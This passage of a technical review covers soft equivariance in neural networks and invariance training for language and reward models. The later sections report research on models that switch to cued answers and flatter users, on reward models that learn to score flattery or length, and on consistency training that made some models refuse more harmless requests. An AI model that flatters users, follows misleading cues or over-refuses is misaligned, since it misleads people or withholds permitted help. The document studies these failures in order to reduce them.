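Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and swapping the inputs should swap the outputs. If the rows of W are 3 1 / 2 5, swapping both its rows and its columns gives 5 2 / 1 3. The average of the two matrices is 4 1.5 / 1.5 4, which is equivariant. Subtracting this average from W leaves −1 −0.5 / 0.5 1, whose squared entries sum to 2.5, so the penalty is 2.5λ.

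For large groups, Berndt and Stühmer calculate the projection in the frequency domain. An equivariant layer cannot turn one frequency into another, so the projection deletes the weights that connect different frequencies and averages the remaining blocks. They also prove that the network's equivariance error is at most a constant times the sum of ‖W − P(W)‖ over its layers, if the nonlinearities between layers are equivariant. A small penalty therefore guarantees a small error when the constant is moderate. However, a network with a small error can still have a large penalty, for the same reason that drifting weights did not prove a loss of invariance earlier.

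They tested the penalty on three-dimensional medical images, using rotation as the symmetry.

| Task | Ordinary network | Built-in symmetry | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 87.3% | 87.3% | 86.2% |
| Synapses | 71.6% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| Organs | 92.0% | 60.7% | 93.3% |

Berndt and Stühmer attribute the poor result for built-in symmetry on organs to losing the distinction between left and right. Weak penalties also worked best on that task, while stronger ones did on the other two. Size may have contributed to the poor result, because the network with built-in symmetry had only 0.1 million weights, compared with 2 million for the network with the penalty and 18.1 million for the ordinary one.

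In another experiment, they trained three networks to remove the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans. For one network, a pass through the training data took 1,202 seconds with their penalty. With a penalty on randomly rotated copies, it took 2,011 seconds and needed twice as much memory. Image quality was usually slightly better with their penalty, but one network scored higher on one of the two quality measures without any symmetry training.

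### Layers with a bounded error

A penalty does not fix in advance how equivariant the trained network will be. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, therefore restrict the weights so that each linear layer satisfies

‖f(gx) − g′f(x)‖ / (‖J‖ ‖x‖) ≤ η

J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and dividing by its size again rules out simply shrinking the outputs.

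For an invariant layer, they start from the generator of the transformation, the matrix that gives the rate at which each input begins to change. Its singular values show how strongly the transformation affects different directions in the input. The layer's weights may use only directions whose singular value is below a cut-off b, which gives the limit

η = b·r·√n + ε

Here n is the number of generators and r measures the size of the group. For rotations of a flat image, n = 1 and r = π. The term ε comes from approximating a large transformation by its initial rate of change, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is small.

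For shifts, this construction is a low-pass filter. When a wave shifts, its values change at a rate proportional to its frequency, so the cut-off removes every frequency above a limit. A very low cut-off leaves only the average brightness, which makes the layer fully invariant. Raising the cut-off lets the layer use coarse patterns too, and small shifts then change its output only slightly. In a linear layer, relying on low frequencies and tolerating small shifts are therefore closely related, but a deeper network can be invariant to shifts and still use high frequencies, as the amplitude example showed.

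Rahman and colleagues added such layers to existing networks and trained the networks further. On ImageNet, a vision transformer's accuracy rose from 81.67% to 82.28% on upright images and from 77.29% to 80.56% on images rotated by up to 30 degrees. A standard-pose method reached 76.51% on upright images and 75.81% on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every network needed more training because it had a new output layer. There, the new layers improved accuracy on upright images by at most 0.3 points, so part of the gain on ImageNet may come from the extra training.

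Another test was to predict pedestrians' paths in five public places. A transformer with exact rotational equivariance had a larger average error than an ordinary transformer in four of the five. The adjustable layers gave the lowest average error in all five, which fits the idea that streets and entrances make some directions more likely than others.

### What a soft symmetry leaves in the network

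Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025), in *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks*, tested whether a network trained to ignore a transformation still contains information about it. They trained a network on digits rotated by quarter turns and penalized differences between its internal activity for an image and for a rotated copy. A linear classifier trained on that activity identified the rotation correctly 60.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

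They also prove that this is the normal outcome for networks built from sufficiently smooth functions. Training by gradient descent almost surely leaves the activities for the rotated copies of an image linearly independent, unless the architecture forces them to be dependent. The penalty shrinks the differences between these activities without eliminating them. In the two-input model, a penalty with λ = 10 left a weight of 0.01 on x₂, and a later layer could multiply that small signal by 100. A low invariance error at the output therefore shows that the network makes little use of the information, but the information may still be present.

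The effect of a penalty also depends on which layer it acts on. Lee and colleagues trained a vision transformer without labels and added an equivariance penalty to a middle layer. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the network's output rose by 0.84 percentage points on ImageNet. When they moved the penalty to later layers, the network became more equivariant but less accurate.

### Learning how far a transformation can go

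All of these methods need a known transformation. Augerino (Benton et al., 2020) learns the range of the transformation. Its prediction is the network's average output over several copies of the input, each rotated, for example, by a random angle between −μ and μ. Gradient descent adjusts μ along with the weights.

The ordinary loss gives gradient descent no reason to widen the range. Without transformations, the network is least constrained and fits the training data most easily, so μ shrinks to zero. Augerino therefore subtracts a reward for wide ranges, and the objective becomes

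loss − λ‖μ‖

If the loss stays constant until μ reaches 45 degrees and then rises as k(μ − 45)², the objective is lowest at

μ = 45 + λ/(2k)

The learned range therefore lies slightly above the true tolerance, by an amount that depends on λ and on how steeply the loss rises.

*Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort, 2022) extended the idea to choosing among several transformations. Each layer of its method, AugNet, takes a weighted average of differently transformed copies of its input, with weights w that add up to one. Augerino's reward fails here because training can put all the weight on one transformation with a range of zero and still increase the reward by widening the ranges of the unused transformations. AugNet instead rewards the size of the products wμ, where μ is a transformation's range, so widening a range increases the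 reward only if that transformation has a nonzero weight.

One experiment tested AugNet on noisy waves from four classes, centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8 hertz. Within each class, the frequency varied by up to 0.5 hertz either way. The available transformations were shifting the frequency, adding noise and randomising phases. AugNet learned to use the frequency shift, with a range of 0.5 hertz.

This range reflects the gap between the classes. The fastest waves in the lowest class have a frequency of 2.5 hertz, and the slowest in the next class have a frequency of 3.5 hertz. If each shifts by 0.5 hertz towards the other, they meet at 3 hertz, and larger shifts would make the classes overlap. If the classes were centred on 2, 6 and 10 hertz, with the same variation within each, the gap would be 3 hertz and the classes would not overlap until the shifts exceeded 1.5 hertz.

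A learned range is therefore evidence of how much of a transformation this kind of network can ignore while still fitting the training data. It does not show how another trained network behaves. For example, a classifier trained on the same waves without AugNet could correctly label every wave between 3.5 and 4.5 hertz but fail at 3.4 hertz, because it saw no such wave in training. Rommel and colleagues found that networks trained on the original waves were considerably less invariant to frequency shifts than those trained with augmentation, although the task tolerated the same shifts in both cases.

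As with orbit averaging, AugNet is invariant because it averages over transformed copies of the input, not because the network that processes each copy is invariant. This is why AugNet was almost completely invariant even with very small networks, whereas augmentation worked less well for the smallest ones. On CIFAR-10, AugNet reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for Augerino, 86.6% without augmentation and 93.6% with the standard hand-chosen crops and flips.

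### Learning the transformation itself

*Learning Equivariant Models by Discovering Symmetries with Learnable Augmentations* (Santos Escriche and Jegelka, 2025) introduces SEMoLA, a method that learns the generator of an unknown transformation. SEMoLA uses one or more learned generators to transform the data at random, and trains the network on the results with a weighted loss like REMUL's. Three smaller terms discourage transformations that barely change the input, generators that duplicate one another, and generators with many nonzero entries. A wrong symmetry makes the task harder to learn, so gradient descent moves the generator towards a symmetry that fits the labels.

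On rotated digits, SEMoLA searched among shifts, rotations, scalings and shears. The generator it learned had a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. In a harder test, the training digits were rotated no more than 90 degrees from upright, and the test digits were rotated further.

| Method | Similarity to true rotation | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|---|
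| Ordinary network | – | 55.2% |
| Augerino, adapted to unknown symmetries | 0.34 | 57.7% |
| LieGAN, then augmentation | 0.75 | 91.6% |
| SEMoLA | 0.99 | 90.8% |
| Augmentation with the true rotations | 1 | 99.1% |

LieGAN looks for transformations that leave the distribution of the inputs unchanged, which is difficult when half of the orientations are missing. SEMoLA, which uses the labels, found the rotation more reliably. But its accuracy varied by several points between runs and was no higher than LieGAN's, so a nearly correct generator did not guarantee the full benefit of the symmetry.

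SEMoLA also came close to augmentation with the true symmetry when predicting an energy level of small molecules, with an average error of 37.1 millielectronvolts, compared with 36.5 for augmentation and 52.7 without symmetry. The experimenter still has to state how many generators to look for, and the method can't represent some symmetries that include reflections.

*A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (Otto, Zolman and colleagues, 2025) shows that enforcing a symmetry and discovering one use the same equation, which sets the Lie derivative to zero. Gruver and colleagues used this derivative to measure equivariance, and it is linear in both the function F and the generator H. Enforcing a symmetry means fixing H and solving for F, while discovering one means fixing F and solving for H.

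Take the function F(x) = ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂. When the input begins to rotate, F changes at the rate

2(b − a)x₁x₂ + c(x₁² − x₂²)

For F to be invariant to rotation, this expression must be zero for every input, so a = b and c = 0. The circle example for LieGG used the same equation, but started with a known F and solved for the movement that leaves it unchanged. For F(x) = x₁² + 4x₂², that movement follows an ellipse and is not a rotation.

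If F is a trained network, the result describes that network. Otto and colleagues use a related calculation to find the symmetries of a surface from data points on it. The two results can differ, because a network may fail to learn a symmetry of its data or learn one that the data lack. For training, they propose penalizing the sum of the singular values of the map from generators to Lie derivatives. This penalty favours functions that preserve as many candidate symmetries as possible and break one only if the data contain enough evidence against it.

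### Whether built-in symmetry still helps at scale

With enough data and compute, an unconstrained network might learn any useful symmetry. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, a 2024 system that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Its designers replaced built-in rotational equivariance with data augmentation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) cites it and a system that generates molecular shapes as influential cases in which researchers found no benefit from equivariant architectures. Both designs succeeded, but they do not show how performance would change with scale if symmetry were the only difference between models.

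Brehmer and colleagues made a more controlled comparison between an ordinary transformer and one with built-in equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Both predicted the movement of colliding rigid objects from 400,000 simulated scenes. The training compute ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For a compute budget C, the lowest achievable loss was approximately

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

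equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's loss was about half as large throughout this range. The fitted curves approach each other slowly and would meet at about 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the curves really converge.

The advantage also depends on how one counts compute. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently. By the formula above, an ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss, so training ten times faster would make up for most of the difference.

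With a fixed compute budget, the equivariant network's advantage over the ordinary network was largest when the training set was small. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network trained on the same examples thousands of times, but made no difference when each example appeared only once.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a larger advantage that grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The error fell roughly as 1/C^γ, with a different exponent γ for each architecture. The last column of the table is calculated from these exponents.

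| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent γ | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message passing | Unconstrained | 0.142 | 132-fold |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | Higher-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 6-fold |

The ranking was the same when they measured training time on identical hardware, which answers the main objection to counting operations. Training the unconstrained network with an added loss on five rotated copies of each molecule didn't improve its exponent, and each training step took about six times as much computation. When they reduced the data to 1% and trained for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the exponent again stayed at about 0.14.

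Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for large networks to discover. Their results support this for the architectures they tested, but symmetry alone cannot explain the differences between those architectures. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation, yet their exponents vary far more than the gap between EGNN and the unconstrained network. Much of the improvement must come from what the layers can represent, such as angles among several atoms. The unconstrained network was also a basic one, because ordinary transformers were unstable in these experiments.

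The study also leaves out pre-training. Orb, a successful network for atomic forces without built-in equivariance, is pre-trained to remove noise from atomic structures, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that this makes their results not directly comparable with Orb's. Their largest networks also had to fit on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. A better test of whether the advantage lasts would give a strong unconstrained transformer the same pre-training as an equivariant one and measure both by training time.

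## Invariance training for language models and reward models

Rotating a molecule never changes its energy, but few edits to a text are as certain to leave the correct answer unchanged. Some edits, such as adding the user's opinion to a factual question or reordering the options, should not affect a language model's answer, but they often do. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes tests in which a misleading cue was added to questions that models had already answered correctly. The models switched to the cued answer in 4% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of cue.

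The reorderings of four options form a group of 24 permutations, but most text edits do not form groups. Cutting an answer to half its length discards words that no later edit can restore. Swapping masculine and feminine pronouns twice almost restores the original text, but "her" can correspond to "his" or "him". An edit can also change the correct answer. Replacing "man" with "woman" should not affect advice about a job application, but it may affect advice about medication. Someone therefore has to decide, sometimes prompt by prompt, which edits the model should be invariant to.

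### Consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained a model to ignore a cue in three steps. They gave the model a clean question and recorded its answer y, often with its reasoning. They then added a cue to the question, such as the user's suggestion that B is correct. Finally, they trained the model to give the recorded answer to the cued question, by minimising

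−log(probability of y, given the cued question)

Training doesn't require the correct answer, because the target comes from the model itself. The cue pointed to a random option, so it was sometimes right. The aim was to make the answer unrelated to the cue, not to make the model contradict the user.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 with only one cue, a suggested answer, and tested it on new questions with that cue and eight others. For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the answer changed. The control model was trained on its own answers to clean questions.

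| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

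The effect of the trained cue fell by 86% and that of the other cues by 37% on average. The control accounts for 5 of the 16 points in that average, so some of the gain came from further training on the model's own answers. When the suggestion was always phrased the same way, the effect of untrained cues fell by only 20%. Training reduced the effect of option order no more than the control did, perhaps because a reordered question contains no extra text for the model to ignore.

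The same idea can apply to a model's internal activity. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, minimised

average over layers and words of ‖h(cued) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the activity in the model during training and h₀ is the activity in the original model. The average covers only the text after the cue, where the two prompts match word for word. As a preliminary test, they copied the clean activity directly into a small model while it read the cued prompt. The share of questions on which it resisted a wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%.

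They then trained five models on outputs or on activity. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of questions on which the model resisted a wrong suggestion, and the second is its percentage accuracy on the same multiple-choice test without suggestions.

| Model | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
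| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

Resistance rose by about 10 to 15 points in the four Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions, gained little, and its accuracy fell slightly. The source of the target answers mattered much more for this model. When Irpan and colleagues trained it on old answers from GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to 66.4%.

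The two methods seem to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs made the model's internal activity on clean and cued prompts less similar, even as its answers became more consistent. Irpan and colleagues also applied both methods to prompts that disguise harmful requests. Training on outputs improved resistance to these prompts more, but it also made some models refuse more harmless requests.

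Consistency training relies on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models that already tended to agree with users whether or not the users were right, and the training made them more sycophantic.

### New cues, new positions and correct cues

A model might learn to judge whether a cue is good evidence, or just to rely on the cue less. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested which happens in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* by training two models on the same 1,213 questions with four methods. These included training on outputs, training on activity, and a method from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) that matches attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others.

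The fourth method, rate matching, comes from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If p is the share of answers that pick the cued option, and p₀ is that share without the cue, an answer receives the reward

−(p − p₀)(c − p)

with c = 1 if it picks the cued option and c = 0 otherwise. If p is 0.7 and p₀ is 0.2, picking the cued option earns −0.15 and any other answer earns 0.35. When the two rates are equal, all the rewards are zero.

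The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that the cue suggested. The other five cues did not appear in training.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B, trained cue | Gemma 2 2B, other cues | Llama 3.1 8B, trained cue | Llama 3.1 8B, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| Outputs | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Activity | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
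| Attention | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Rate matching | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods worked on the trained cue, but most had much less effect on the other cues. Training Llama on outputs made it follow an argument for a wrong answer more often, up from 50.9% to 74.3%, which cancelled the improvements on other cues. Rate matching transferred best, although part of its success with Gemma was spurious. After training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without any cue, and a model that often answers D will seem to resist cues for the other letters.

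These results are less encouraging than those of Chua and colleagues, who used about 10,000 examples, varied the cue's position in the prompt and included written reasoning. Gupta and colleagues always placed the training cue before the question and asked for a single letter. Training on activity cut Llama's cue-following by 93% when the cue came before the question, but by only 7% when it came at the end of the prompt. Placing the cue at several positions during output training made that training work for cues at the end too, but halved its effect on cues at the start for Llama.

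None of the methods taught the models to keep following correct cues. On questions that Llama answered wrongly without help, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 66% of the time before activity training and 18% afterwards. The rate at which it followed wrong suggestions on the same questions fell from 57% to 15%. This is expected, since ignoring the cue always minimises the objective. Two attempts to choose training targets according to whether the cue was right mostly weakened the training's effect overall.

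Gupta and colleagues also found that the mechanism behind cue-following remained after training, just as the image networks still encoded a rotation they had learned to ignore. They replaced the activity of a few attention heads, the units that move information between words, with its value for the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, while doing the same to random heads corrected at most 12%.

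### Models that cannot see the order of options

The problem of option order has an exact solution because the permutations form a group. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) separates two failures: positional bias, which is an overall preference for a position such as the first, and permutation sensitivity, which is any change in the answer probabilities when the options are reordered. A model that favours the first option on half of the questions and the last on the other half could have no overall preference and still be highly sensitive to order.

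One remedy is to run the model on every order of the options and take a majority vote, much like averaging over an orbit. With five options, this takes 120 runs. Another is to have the model restore the options to a fixed order, which is the counterpart of a standard pose, but *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer with only attention layers cannot learn to do this. A separate program could sort the options alphabetically, which would make the answer independent of the original order, though the model might still favour whichever option came first alphabetically.

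*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) builds the invariance into the model. A transformer gets word order from position numbers and from a mask that lets each word draw only on earlier ones, and *Set-LLM* changes both. If the options begin at position 6, the first word of every option is numbered 6, the second 7, and so on. The new mask lets words in the question draw on all the options, but words in one option cannot draw on another.

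Without the second rule, the model could not tell "Paris is great, London is awful" from "London is great, Paris is awful", because the two contain the same words at the same positions when both clauses start from the same number. The rule ensures that "great" draws on only one of the cities.

Reordering the options now reorders the internal activity in the same way, so each layer is equivariant and the final answer is invariant. Egressy and Stühmer prove this for any weights. Existing models still need further training to work with the new numbering and mask, and the options cannot have labels such as A and B, because these would reveal an order. Computers round sums slightly differently when the terms are added in a different order, so exact invariance required higher numerical precision. Egressy and Stühmer tested five models and report accuracy equal to or better than ordinary models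 on randomly ordered options. The advantage was larger when a model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly in every order.

### Counterfactual invariance

No comparable design exists for a property such as tone or length, and it is often hard to write a second version of a text that differs in nothing else. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined the goal without requiring such pairs. Let Z be the property that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

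f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. Since X(z′) usually does not exist, they derived consequences that one can check in ordinary data. The right check depends on how the data arose.

If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and an outside factor affects both the label and Z, the predictions should have the same distribution for every value of Z. If the label causes the text, as when a critic's opinion of a film shapes the review, the distributions need to match only among texts with the same label. Training enforces the appropriate condition with a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that is zero when they are the same:

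marginal penalty = MMD(predictions for Z = 0, predictions for Z = 1)

conditional penalty = the same distance, calculated separately for each label and added up

Suppose 70% of the comedies and 30% of the horror films in a dataset are good. A predictor that identifies the good films perfectly still incurs a marginal penalty, because it labels a larger share of the comedies good. Its conditional penalty is zero, because it treats good comedies and good horror films alike.

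Veitch and colleagues replaced common words such as "the" in product reviews with marked versions that correlated with the rating. Changing the marks flipped some of the model's predictions, and the conditional penalty, which suited these data, reduced that share to 1.4%. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, with a large loss of accuracy. In another dataset where the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the property it was supposed to ignore.

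Even the right penalty cannot guarantee invariance. For example, if half the reviews in each genre are formal, a predictor could label formal reviews of comedies and informal reviews of horror films "good" and the rest "bad". It would label half of each genre "good", so the marginal penalty would be zero, yet changing the genre of any single review would reverse the prediction.

### Reward models

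A reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. It learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred, by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

If people often prefer longer or more flattering answers, the reward model may learn to score length or flattery, and the language model will then produce more of it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, added an MMD penalty to this loss. For length, they sorted the answers into bins and penalised differences in the distribution of rewards between every pair of bins:

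λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′)

A conditional version does this separately for preferred and rejected answers.

To test flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning, they generated 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The theory of Veitch and colleagues predicts this ranking, because the experimenters placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label caused that part of the text.

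The improvement may be much smaller than it looks. If each answer independently had a 96.8% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 answers would contain it for only about 20% of prompts. The figure for the ordinary reward model would correspond to a 99.8% chance. The users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the test measured the use of a stock phrase, not agreement with falsehoods.

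For length, a stronger penalty led the reward model to rank shorter answers higher. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates the features that should affect the reward from those that should not. On math problems, its average reward varied little with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins. A nearly constant average does not show that padding a particular answer would leave its reward unchanged, for the same reason that a zero penalty does not prove invariance.

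The results for sentiment were mixed. Wang and colleagues filtered review datasets so that every positive review mentioned a certain topic, such as food. On restaurant reviews, both penalties greatly reduced the resulting bias and raised accuracy above 94%. On film reviews that mentioned the topic, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6%, while the marginal penalty raised it to 88.0%. Reviewers' opinions cause their reviews, so in theory the conditional penalty should have been the better choice here.

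### Matching answers instead of words

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem that the same edit matters for some requests but not others. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. An automated process, following rules developed with experts, labelled whether the two prompts in each pair should receive the same response. For pairs that should, the researchers compared the quality of the responses, since two good responses can be worded differently.

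Comparing average rewards across the two prompts is unreliable. If a reward model added 2 to every score under the prompt about a man, its training loss would stay the same, because that loss compares only answers to the same prompt. The averages would then differ by 2 even for identical answers. Demir and colleagues therefore scored both sets of answers under one prompt x:

gap = average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′))

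Here y is an answer to x, y′ is an answer to the other prompt, and τ swaps the race or gender words in y′ so that it fits x. Training penalises the square of this gap and the square of the corresponding gap under the other prompt.

The experiments started from a small model whose fine-tuning data contained no references to people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful but also more dependent on race and gender. The new penalty gave the most consistent open-ended answers of the methods tested. A simpler penalty on differences in the predicted next word did well on benchmarks with fixed choices, but the model trained with it still inserted phrases about race or gender into longer answers. Every method slowed the growth of bias without preventing it. When training also included prompts where race or gender was relevant, applying the penalty only to pairs where neither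 was relevant preserved the quality of the answers that needed to differ.
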